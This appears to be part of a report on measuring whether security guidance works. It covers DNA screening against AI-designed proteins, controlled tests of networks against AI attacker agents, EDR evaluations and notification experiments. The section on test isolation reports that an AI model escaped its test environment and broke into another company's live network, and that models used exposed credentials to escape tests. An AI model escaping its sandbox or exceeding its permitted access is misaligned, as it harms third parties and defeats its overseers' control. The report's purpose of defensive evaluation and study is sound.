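The British guidance is more detailed about customers than about software. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask for updated information every 18 months. For sequences from some regulated organisms, they should also ask for proof that the customer may legally have them. In the EU, *Closing the implementation gap* calls for one framework for screening and customer checks across all member states, so suppliers would not have to learn 27 sets of rules.

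None of these documents appears to require a company to retest its software whenever AI design tools improve. The American policy comes closest, because NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and red-team both screeners and suppliers. But the policy allows up to four years between reviews, and NIST's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money is certain, given how much NIST has to do in a short time.

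Four years is a long time for screening software. If officials had reviewed their rules in November 2022, they could have waited until November 2026 to review them again. Between those dates, Horvitz and Wittmann found the flaw, software makers patched it, *Science* published the study and the team tested the patched tools on fragments. NTI proposes that Congress require a review every two years and authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. IDT lists continuous evaluation against new redesigned proteins among the study's recommendations.

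New design tools, rather than fixed dates, could also trigger retests. The 2026 fragment test measured how different a redesigned protein has to be before each screening tool starts to miss it. When a new design tool appears, NIST could use harmless proteins to measure how much the tool can change a protein before the protein stops working. If that amount is close to a screening tool's limit, the screening tool's maker would have to patch and retest it to keep its approval.

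## Testing defences against AI attackers in controlled environments

Testers can check screening software against a stored set of sequences, but a network defence has to cope with an attacker who tries something else when the first attempt fails. The most direct test is to run the same AI attacker against two copies of a network that are identical except that one has the recommended control.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether dividing its network would stop an AI agent that has taken over a receptionist's computer. Its engineers build a small copy of the network with invented patients and new passwords. They test an AI attacker on the copy, leaving it undivided in half of the runs and dividing it in the other half. Every run uses the same model version, tools, instructions, starting account and spending limit, and the engineers restore the copy after each one. They do the two kinds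 of run in random order so that an update to the model or the security software affects both.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed | How far along the attack chain the agent got | The last few steps may do nearly all the damage |
| Full compromises | How often the agent took over the records server | Small differences need many runs to detect |
| Time to detection | Minutes from the agent's first action to the first alert | Leaving out undetected runs makes detection look faster |
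| Attacker's cost | Total spending divided by the number of successes | A large increase may still be cheap for a criminal |
| False alarms | Alerts on harmless activity | A laboratory network has few real users |
| Disruption | Ordinary tasks that failed or took longer | Test scripts don't behave like tired nurses |

If the hospital detects three intrusions after 10, 20 and 30 minutes and misses two, the average detection time for those three is 20 minutes. The median for all five is a fairer figure. It is 30 minutes, counting the missed intrusions as taking longer to detect than any of the others.

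A security control can make attacks much more expensive and still may not deter the attacker. If ten runs cost $100 each and six succeed, each success costs $167. If the control raises the price of a run to $150 and only two of the ten succeed, each success costs $750. That 4.5-fold increase would hardly deter a gang that expects a large ransom. The extra time an attack takes may matter more, because it gives staff longer to notice it.

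The last two measures are hard to get in a laboratory. Microsoft recommends trialling new blocking policies on the real network for 30 days, during which the policy only logs what it would have blocked (Prinos and Brush, *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, 2026). The hospital could then count the clinical programs that the policy would have stopped before any nurse lost access to one.

### How many runs are enough

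Suppose the attacker takes over the flat network in 6 of 10 runs and the divided one in 2 of 10. This difference could easily be due to chance. If the eight successes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, the two groups would differ by at least this much 17% of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.17), well above the usual 5% cut-off. A 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about −2 to 67 percentage points, so dividing the network might do almost nothing or might stop most attacks.

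An inconclusive result is not evidence that the control failed. Even if dividing the network really cut the success rate from 60% to 20%, ten runs on each side would give a significant result only about a quarter of the time. To raise that chance, called the power of the test, to 80%, the usual formula for the number of runs on each side is

*n* ≈ [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

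where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 sets the 5% cut-off and the 0.84 sets the power. With rates of 60% and 20%, *n* comes to about 23. Fisher's test is more cautious than the formula and needs about 28. A smaller effect is much more expensive to detect: a fall from 60% to 40% needs about 97 runs on each side.

The price of running the model is no longer a serious obstacle to this kind of testing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Zorz. At that rate, 46 runs would cost about $7,700 and take a month if done one after another, or a few days if spread across ten copies of the network. Building a realistic copy of a network probably costs far more than the runs.

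Recording the step each run reaches can reduce the number of runs needed, because it gives more information than recording only that the run failed. If a control lowers the average from 26 steps to 18, and the standard deviation is about 7 steps, 13 runs with the control and 13 without it are enough. The hospital should choose its main measure before the first run, because if it picks from six measures afterwards, one may well look good by chance.

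### What AISI has published on defended networks

When it tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. By early December it had delivered part of this with Zero Energy, a range that has automated endpoint protection, a dedicated workstation for administrators, single sign-on, and signed or encrypted internal traffic, but no person or AI agent responding to alerts. AISI does not appear to have published a result from any range with active responders.

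Zero Energy compared only attackers. AISI published no matching runs with a control added or removed, so a defender can't tell which protections slowed the models down. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, which might have given a security team plenty of time to intervene if it had seen an alert.

The range could still serve as a baseline. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its original attempts. If AISI added a response team and ran the model another 12 times, the team would have to stop at least five attempts for the difference to be statistically significant. Thesis9 reports that AISI's next version will instead have separate starting points outside and inside the network, which should show whether a control prevents the break-in or limits the intruder afterwards.

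A private test offers tentative evidence that detection may be holding up better than other defences. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* scores evasion separately from other skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 51% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are isolated tasks, so the hospital should not assume that its own alerts would catch the newer model. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened".

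### Five attacker profiles against AI defenders

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, tested AI attackers against active defenders. They wanted to know whether investigators could still identify a hacking group by its methods, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. Each imitation attacked two cyber ranges. One resembled a technology company's network of about 20 machines, and the other was a military exercise with about 15 machines in two organisations.

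An AI defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and then the attacker had about five and a half hours. The defender was either Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics, which employs several of the team. The table shows how many machines the attacker fully controlled in each of the 20 runs.

| Range and defender | APT28 | APT29 | APT41 | APT44 | Lazarus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
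| Enterprise, Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Enterprise, alias2-mini | 12 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Military, Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Military, alias2-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Balassone and colleagues classed all ten enterprise runs as compromises. They classed nine of the military runs as successful defences and the other as a draw, in which the attacker crashed the range's console. They conclude that network layout alone decided the outcome. An intruder could move around the enterprise range easily after the first break-in, while the military range had isolated sections with gateways between them.

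That is encouraging for a hospital about to divide its network, but the study can't separate the effect of the layout from that of the ranges' other differences. The enterprise range also had factory-set passwords on its firewalls and monitoring tools, and people had reused passwords across services. In the team's earlier work, an AI attacker facing no defender took over the enterprise range in about 4 hours but needed about 48 hours, spread over several sessions, for the military one. An attacker with five and a half hours would probably not have finished the military range even without a defender.

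Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans. They may be right about those sessions, but the study had no undefended runs with the same five profiles and time limit, so we can't tell how much the defenders contributed. In the earlier work, adding AI defenders reduced attackers' success by 0% to 55%.

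Ten compromises out of ten against none out of ten gives a *p*-value of about 0.00001, which all but rules out chance as the reason the two ranges gave different results. But the result is very weak evidence about isolated sections in general, because the study compared only one network with one other. A better test would use four versions of the enterprise range: flat or divided, each with the factory passwords left in place or changed. If changing the passwords provided most of the protection, the hospital could have that protection in a week, while it waits for the money to divide its network.

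The runs provide some evidence for that possibility. In two of the enterprise runs, the Opus defender changed the staff and administrator passwords before the attack, and the attacker compromised only two machines in one run and three in the other. It compromised an average of six in the remaining three runs. However, the defender chose when to change the passwords, and two runs is a very small sample.

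The win-or-lose classification leaves out how many machines each attacker took over. In the enterprise range, every attacker profile took over more machines when alias2-mini was defending than when Opus 4.6 was, with averages of 9.8 and 4.6 machines respectively. All five comparisons would go the same way by chance one time in 16, so the defender's model probably mattered too. The classification was also inconsistent. The study's definition of a compromise required control of the whole domain or at least three machines, but the loss of two machines counted as a compromise in the enterprise range and as a successful defence in the military one, where the attacker got in after the defender's session had ended.

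In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attackers also took over Velociraptor, a program that security teams use to investigate and manage computers remotely, and used it to send their own commands. A hospital that buys such a tool should include it among the targets in its test, because testing only whether the tool catches intruders will miss the case in which an intruder logs in to it.

Some defenders caused damage themselves. One caused five incidents with overly aggressive security settings, and another left a readable password in a temporary folder, where the attacker found it. In three of the five enterprise runs with alias2-mini, the defender either never noticed the attacker or locked itself out. On a hospital network, a defender that breaks five services to stop one intruder could do more harm than the intruder. Martin reports that an official at Britain's NCSC warned in September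 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

The defender took between 8 minutes and more than 2 hours to detect the attacker, and in three runs never did. It usually detected attackers through their network scans and large numbers of failed logins. All five attacker profiles started with these noisy techniques, so the study was closer to testing one attacker repeatedly than to testing five. None of the attackers used custom malware or encrypted their communications, and a quieter attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer.

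### Testing with commercial security products

Both ranges used open-source defensive tools. Many organisations instead buy a commercial endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, software that watches individual computers for malicious behaviour and can block it. Prinos and Brush work at Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero, an automated attacker for security tests. They ran NodeZero 20 times against a laboratory network of eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR. Between attacks, one of two AI agents chose which Defender policies to switch on.

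In these tests, Defender's records were a poor basis for judging a policy. Defender reports some events only once an hour for each process, with the time of the first occurrence. A policy against stealing stored credentials fired 55 times while the attacker made 370 attempts. Most or all of those alerts came from ordinary Windows and cloud processes, so the policy may have caught none of the attempts, rather than the 15% that the counts suggest. Another policy, against running commands remotely, fired 47 times for 66 attacker actions, mostly on processes the attacker had started. A buyer who compared only the number of alerts would rate the two policies about equally.

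It was also hard to tell what had blocked an attack. Defender has an automatic layer that cuts off suspicious user accounts without waiting for a policy. Of about 4,760 blocks recorded after the agents changed the settings, the automatic layer made all but 51. The policies' true share is probably higher than the recorded 1%, because the hourly limit applies only to their events. Still, a hospital that switched on a recommended policy and then saw hundreds of blocks could easily credit the policy for blocks the automatic layer had made.

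The automatic layer also changed during the experiment. Two attacks on the same network, two days apart and with no policies switched on, produced 111 and 991 automatic blocking events. If the hospital had tested without a control on the first day and with it on the second, it would have seen a ninefold increase in blocks that had nothing to do with the control. Old alerts also raised the machines' risk scores, which led Defender to shut down the next test early. Prinos and Brush began clearing the alerts between runs and recommend reporting the automatic layer's blocks separately. Running the tests with and without the control in random order would help separate the control's effect from any remaining drift.

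The laboratory left out Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets, because its virtual machines lacked the hardware support the feature needs. AISI turned it off in Zero Energy because it worked badly on virtual machines. Many real computers can run Credential Guard, so virtual ranges may overstate how easily an attacker can steal credentials from a well-configured computer.

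The largest public record of EDR tests comes from MITRE, which runs real attackers' known methods against products that vendors have entered. Shen and colleagues analysed 16,400 detection results from 37 vendors in these evaluations. According to Prinos and Brush's summary of the analysis, products tend to report a multi-step attack as separate alerts, and a single alert carries too little confidence to trigger a response. A product could therefore detect eight of an attack's ten steps and still fail to stop it. The hospital should ask a vendor at which step its product connected the alerts into one incident, and whether it then stopped the attack.

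A product that covers many ATT&CK techniques may still miss attacks that use them. In another study that Prinos and Brush cite, rules from three products covered about half of the ATT&CK techniques, and two products that covered the same technique did not necessarily catch the same attack. MITRE's public results also omit the settings that vendors changed to improve their scores, so a hospital that installs a product with its default settings may get much weaker protection than the published score implies.

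### Ways a good result can mislead

Testing with a weak attacker makes a control look more effective than it is. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and Booz Allen warns that testing a model without its usual tools materially understates the risk. Token limits can also make a control look better than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. If a control adds 20 million tokens of work and the tester stops every run at 80 million, the control will seem to block most attacks, although a real attacker could get past it by spending about $46 more. Testers can check for this by repeating some failed runs with a limit several times higher.

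A model may also have seen the range, or a published account of it, during training, which can make both the model and a control look more effective than they are. If the model has memorised one route and the new control happens to close it, the attack fails, even though an attacker who had explored the network would have found another. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports a related case in which the model scored 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws but 39% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Keeping ranges private and changing their machine names, passwords and routes between tests reduces the problem.

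Defenders, like makers of screening software, can tune their rules to a test. The hospital's engineers should therefore adjust the rules using half of the attack scenarios and keep the other half for the final test.

In most tests the attacker doesn't know which control it will face, but a criminal can buy the same EDR product and practise. The hospital should run a second round in which the attacker gets a description of the control and a few trial attempts. If the control first cuts successes from 6 in 10 to 2 in 10, but they rise to 5 in 10 after practice, it probably does little more than delay attackers. Zero Energy suggests that current models would use the practice well, since both successful models formed and tested hypotheses about the defences and built their own tools.

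Practising against AI attackers makes it more important to isolate the test environment. Booz Allen describes how a model escaped its test environment in July and broke into another company's live network. AISI kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet. A hospital's copy of its network should also be disconnected, and it should contain no working passwords from the real network, because models have previously used exposed credentials to escape tests.

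### When to test again

A test result is valid for the attacker used in the test and may not hold for a stronger one. Booz Allen had to add new rankings to its report after stronger models came out. As with screening software, a new capability is a better reason to retest than a scheduled date.

Repeating the full comparison for every new model would be wasteful. If the old attacker succeeded in 20% of runs with the control in place, the hospital can first run the new model ten times against the same control, for about $1,700 in total at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Five or more successes would trigger a full comparison. The chance of this is 3% if the new model's true success rate is still 20%, and 83% if it is 60%.

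| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| A developer releases a model that clearly beats the last one tested | Ten runs with the control, then a full comparison if five or more succeed |
| The maker of the security product changes its automatic features | Both versions of the network, since the old baseline no longer applies |
| The hospital adds a supplier connection or moves a system to the cloud | Ten runs that start from the new connection or system |
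| Nothing on this list happens for five months | Ten runs with the strongest model available |

Five months is close to AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks. If models improve faster than that, they will trigger the first row more often.

Few hospitals could run this programme themselves. Health-ISAC or a national agency could maintain one range that resembles a typical hospital, test the most commonly recommended controls on it, and send members the results. If a control failed against a new closed model, hospitals would have a few months to add another before a downloadable model caught up, or less if attackers could get past the closed model's safeguards.

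## Measuring whether guidance is followed and reduces harm

A controlled test shows what a defence does once somebody has installed it, but guidance can fail before then. Suppose Health-ISAC sends its members a rule that catches an intruder listing the accounts on a network. The email may go to someone who left last year. An analyst who gets it may not realise that the rule needs logs her pharmacy's computers don't send, or may have no time to install it. Even if a hospital installs the rule, it may suffer just as many breaches because intruders find the accounts some other way.

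Each of these failures needs a different remedy, so an agency has to measure them separately.

| Question | Measure | Easier figure that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the guidance arrive? | Share of hospitals where the person responsible confirms having it | Emails sent |
| Did they understand it? | Share who can name the systems it covers and the steps it requires | Page views |
| Did they carry it out? | Share of affected systems that pass an outside scan or test | Organisations that report having acted |
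| Did harm fall? | Breaches and days of lost service, compared with similar hospitals still waiting for the guidance | Breach reports before and after |

### Experiments with vulnerability notices

The best evidence on the first three questions comes from researchers who scan the internet for a known flaw, email the operators of some of the affected computers, and then scan again.

One such experiment concerned Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. Three weeks after the flaw became public in April 2014, hundreds of thousands of computers were still vulnerable. The researchers left out embedded devices, which many operators had no way to patch, and traced most of the rest to 4,648 contact addresses. They emailed a random half of the contacts on 28 April and the other half on 7 May, and rescanned the computers every eight hours.

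| Time since the first emails | Operators who had begun patching, emailed group | Operators who had begun patching, waiting group |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The emails clearly worked, but about two-thirds of the emailed operators who had begun patching by the eighth day would have done so anyway. After the second half received their emails, the patching rate in both groups reached about 57%. The experiment therefore shows that the emails led operators to patch sooner, but not whether they led any to patch who otherwise never would have.

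All 17 operators who answered a survey knew about Heartbleed before the notification email came. Some said their own scans must have missed the vulnerable computers, so the emails probably helped by identifying specific machines.

Heartbleed also shows why understanding needs its own measure. Attackers could have stolen the secret key behind a website's certificate, so a full repair meant installing the patch and then getting a new certificate with a new key. Only 10% of the popular websites known to have been vulnerable replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those that did reused the old key. A survey covering only the patch would have counted many half-finished repairs as complete.

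*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested which route and wording worked best for warning operators about insecure systems. The study covered industrial control systems that anyone could reach online, servers and routers with a firewall fault, and computers that attackers could use to flood other people's networks with traffic. The researchers randomly assigned operators to different kinds of notice. They emailed some directly and relied on a national computer emergency response team or US-CERT, the American government's team, to warn the others.

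| Route | Firewall fault: operators who acted within two days | Exposed industrial systems: operators who acted within two days |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed email to the operator | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| National response team | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| US-CERT | 1.4% | 1.0% |

These differences probably have more to do with delivery than the sender's authority. Operators in the US-CERT group did no better than those who received no notice, and the team suspects that US-CERT never passed the warnings on. In a separate experiment with hacked websites, researchers sent notices from an individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation, and the sender's reputation made no significant difference to the clean-up.

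Detailed emails did over 50% better than short ones after two days, but the gap narrowed later and was not statistically significant. When the details were on a web page instead, only about 17% of recipients followed the link. Translating the firewall notices into German or Dutch seemed to make them less effective, perhaps because some recipients mistook a translated message from an American university for phishing.

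Even the best notices had a modest effect. Two weeks after a detailed email, about three times as many operators of industrial systems had acted as in the group that got no notice, but no kind of notice got more than 18% of operators to fix anything. Many who acted fixed only some of their computers. A second email a month later made no measurable difference, although the smallest of those comparisons had only 92 operators in one group and 93 in the other. Notices had no significant effect on the computers used for flooding, whose operators had heard similar warnings for years and had less to gain from a fix because the flood hits somebody else.

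*Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) measured whether reports about vulnerable web applications reached anyone separately from whether they led to fixes. Of 35,832 reports, only 2,064 (5.8%) reached anyone. When an owner read the report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. If each report covered one application, readers fixed about 2.3% of the total. Yet about a quarter of the applications were no longer exploitable after a month, so most of the fixes had nothing to do with a notice that anyone read. An agency in that position should spend money on finding the right contacts before paying to improve the wording.

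Later researchers looked for ways to get people to act. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, list mistrust and a perceived lack of importance among the obstacles to earlier campaigns. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied a much stronger measure, quarantining a vulnerable system until its owner fixes it. Quarantine is hard to ignore, but nobody should use it on a device that a patient depends on, such as an infusion pump.

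Each of these notices named a particular fault on a particular computer. Advice such as "divide your network" takes months to follow and gives no starting point, so a national agency should expect a weaker response to it.

### The ransomware warning pilot

CISA sends notices much like the ones that worked best for Li and colleagues. In its ransomware warning pilot, it scans for flaws that ransomware gangs commonly use, and regional staff then phone or email the owner. According to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)*, the notice gives the device's manufacturer, model and internet address, how CISA found the flaw, and how to fix it.

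CISA sent 1,754 notices in 2023. According to CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities*, 852 of them (49%) were followed by a patch, another safeguard or the device's removal from the internet. CISA checked by rescanning, which is better than asking the owners, but it reported no comparison group to show how many of these fixes the notices caused. If two-thirds of the owners who acted would have done so anyway, as in the first eight days of the Heartbleed experiment, the notices caused about 280 of the 852 fixes. The true share could be quite different because the flaws, the owners and the length of follow-up were not the same in the two cases.

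CISA could have tested whether the calls worked with little extra work. It could have called a random half of the owners a week later than the rest, and rescans at the end of that week could have detected a difference of about six percentage points between the groups. A week's delay matters when criminals are using the flaw, but a small regional staff can't phone everyone on the same day anyway, so calling owners in random order would not have increased the average wait.

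### Repair times for exploited flaws

CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws is a form of guidance, because defenders are meant to fix listed flaws before others. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. KBY Technologies reported that on 1 December Britain's NCSC advised patching in hours, which is much faster than that median.

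Another figure, the median time from detecting a listed flaw to closing it, looks much better. It held steady at nine days, according to *Qualys data shows vulnerability backlog widening sharply* (Mitchell, 2026). Qualys, a security company, supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records.

The two medians measure different things. A median for finished repairs leaves out computers that are still vulnerable, much as an average detection time leaves out missed intrusions, and this could produce such a gap. A hospital that reports only finished repairs to its board will appear to fix its computers faster than it does.

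The workload has also grown. The number of instances of listed flaws that Qualys counted rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over its four-year series, though some of the increase may reflect a longer catalogue or more computers being scanned. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. If that is right, telling them again to hurry will achieve little, and they need automatic updates, fewer exposed systems or more staff.

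Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation at 80 days, down from 120. For about 23% of the exploited flaws, attacks began on or before the day of publication. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) cites a Google figure that exploitation came an average of seven days before a patch in 2025. An average can be negative while the median is positive if attackers used a few flaws long before anyone published them. Faster patching can't prevent those early attacks, so repair time doesn't fully measure safety.

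None of these figures measures the catalogue's effect. If CISA had never listed these flaws, they might have taken 60 days to fix, or they might have taken the same 43 days. Qualys' records cover 2022 to 2025, so they can serve as a baseline for the advice that agencies issued in 2026.

### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

The British government's figure for harm is based on insurance claims. In her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said that organisations certified under the scheme were 92% less likely to make a claim than others, and took this as proof that the certificate works. The government published Pye Tait Consulting's independent *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) the same day.

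Organisations choose whether to apply for a certificate, which makes its effect hard to measure. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, held one. Those organisations probably already had better-run computers, more money or more demanding customers.

Suppose the certificate has no effect. A fifth of insured firms are careful and have a 0.2% chance of a claim each year, while the others have a 3% chance. If 1% of all firms get certified and every one of them is careful, about 0.2% of certified firms will make a claim each year, compared with about 2.5% of the rest. The certified firms' claim rate is 92% lower only because the firms that applied were already careful.

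The example works only if careless firms are 15 times as likely to claim as careful ones and no careless firm gets certified. Both conditions are unlikely, so the certificate probably helps somewhat. But the true effect could be 20% or 80%, and the difference matters to a hospital choosing between certification and a new backup system. Claims are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a firm files one only if it notices the attack and decides that claiming is worth a higher premium.

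A lottery would give a better answer. If 2,000 firms applied for free help with certification and the government had money for 1,000, it could draw names and compare claims between winners and losers. The comparison should include winners who never finished the process, because firms that finish are likely to be more careful.

### The November 2026 attack statement

In NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), three officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and used tools noisy enough to be easy to detect. The officials wrote that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by good practice.

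*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker gave an AI agent a healthcare organisation in Argentina as its target and asked it to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a type of vulnerability that web developers have known how to prevent for decades.

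This is good evidence that the usual advice still covers the attacks organisations actually face. The hospital would be making a mistake if it put off patching and bought an exotic "anti-AI" product instead. The evidence is weaker for the quietest attackers, whom the NCSC is least likely to have seen. In the longer passage that CyberScoop quotes, "good practice" is also broad enough to include zero trust, an approach that checks every request for access, even from inside the network. A small hospital could take years to adopt it.

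The share of breaches that a control could have prevented does not measure the effect of an agency's advice to install it. Suppose a control stops 95% of attacks, 40 out of 100 hospitals have it, and an attacker tries all 100. The attacker breaches the 60 hospitals without the control and two of the 40 with it. If every hospital had installed it, 57 of those 62 breaches would not have happened, so the agency could truthfully call 92% of them preventable. But if a national campaign persuades only two more hospitals to install the control, the number of breaches falls from 62 to about 60, or 3%.

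British agencies had been giving much the same advice since at least April, but victims in the autumn still had the old weaknesses, which suggests that many organisations did not follow the advice. Nobody knows how many more attacks there would have been without it, so the rise in attacks doesn't prove that it failed.

### A staged release

Health-ISAC or a national agency could measure the effect of guidance by releasing it in stages. Suppose it wants to evaluate the account-listing rule, along with a day of an engineer's help to install it. It recruits 180 hospitals and randomly assigns them to three groups of 60.

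| Weeks | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Has the rule | Waits | Waits |
| 5–8 | Has the rule | Has the rule | Waits |
| From 9 | Has the rule | Has the rule | Has the rule |

Before the first release, the organisers publish what main outcome they will measure and how they will analyse it. A sensible main outcome is the share of hospitals that pass a harmless test in week 4. A tester with permission lists the accounts from an ordinary computer, and the hospital passes if a staff member responds within an hour. The testers don't know which hospitals have the rule, and the security teams don't know when the test will come. If 20% pass without the rule and 40% with it, comparing 60 hospitals with 120 is just about enough to detect the difference.

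The organisers compare the groups as originally assigned, including the hospitals in group A that never installed the rule. Hospitals that share a security supplier have to go into the same group, because the supplier would probably install the rule for all its customers at once. Assigning them together means each hospital adds less information. With three hospitals per supplier and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the study needs about 250 hospitals instead of 180.

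The organisers would also track who opened the message, who could say which logs the rule needs, and who switched it on. Side effects matter just as much, so they would count false alarms, hours of staff time and interruptions to clinical software, and check whether patching slowed down because the team was busy with the new rule.

A study should also track breaches, but they are too rare to be the main outcome. Suppose 4% of hospitals without a working rule have a serious breach each year, and a working rule halves that risk. Comparing a group where every hospital has a working rule with a group where none does would take about 1,140 hospitals per group for a year. If the release only raises the share of hospitals with a working rule from 20% to 40%, the breach rate falls from 3.6% to 3.2%, and detecting that would take about 32,000 hospitals per group. The United States has about 6,000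 in total. A realistic study can therefore measure whether hospitals get the rule working, but estimating how much the rule helps requires controlled tests.

Making some hospitals wait while others get help is easiest to defend when there aren't enough engineers to help everyone at once, or when nobody knows whether the false alarms will outweigh the benefit. It would be wrong to delay an urgent patch this way. Li and colleagues wanted to warn every operator about the firewall fault before a related study became public, so they kept no untreated group and used the 25 days before the notices as the comparison instead.

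With the figures above, the expected harm from waiting is small. Groups B and C together wait 720 hospital-weeks, during which about 0.55 breaches would occur. Releasing the rule to everyone on the first day would prevent about 0.06 breaches. An independent panel should still be able to end the wait if attackers begin a campaign that the rule would catch.

A detection rule can make recorded breaches rise while real ones fall, by helping hospitals notice more of them. Suppose hospitals without the rule have ten breaches and notice five, while those with it have seven and notice six. Recorded breaches would be 20% higher with the rule, although actual breaches were 30% lower. The organisers therefore need measures that don't depend on the rule, such as days of lost service, or an outside team to search old logs from both groups in the same way.

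**Displacement.** Attackers may move on to hospitals without the control. Suppose two groups of hospitals would each have had ten breaches, and protecting one group shifts five of its breaches to the other. Comparing the groups would show 5 breaches against 15, which looks like a two-thirds reduction even though the total is still 20. Researchers can check for this by protecting a quarter of the hospitals in some regions and three-quarters in others. If attackers are moving, unprotected hospitals should be breached more often in the heavily protected regions. This check would miss attackers who move to another country.

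Cheap AI may reduce displacement, where protecting one target sends attackers to another. CyberScoop reports that money and staff no longer meaningfully limit which targets attackers choose. If a gang can attack every hospital, protecting one diverts fewer attacks to the others, because the gang would have tried to attack them anyway.

### Drills in place of attacks

Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that even a study of every country for decades could not show whether guidance prevents them. If the chance of a serious attack somewhere in the world were 1% a year and better screening halved it, researchers would need about 4,700 years of data with the old screening and as many with the new to detect the change by the usual statistical standards. A decade without an attack would be likely in either case.

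Biosecurity agencies therefore have to measure the steps that come before harm. They can measure how a DNA company handles blind test orders and how often it reports the orders it refuses. A health agency can hold an unannounced drill with harmless samples and record how long a hospital laboratory takes to notice something unusual, whom it calls, and whether anyone answers at the weekend. A biosafety officer can check whether the contents of a freezer match the records.

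Staged release works for these measures too. An agency could send new customer-check instructions to a third of DNA suppliers each quarter, place harmless test orders with all of them, and count the legitimate orders that the new checks delay. It would learn within a year whether suppliers follow the instructions and how often the checks delay ordinary scientists.

The agency could not learn how much a better score reduces the danger. In cyber security, researchers can eventually check whether hospitals that pass the harmless tests suffer fewer breaches, and drop any test that doesn't predict them. There are too few biological attacks to do the same check in biology. A supplier might improve from 70% to 95% on test orders that look nothing like what a real attacker would send, so the agency should ask people who had no part in writing the guidance to design the orders.
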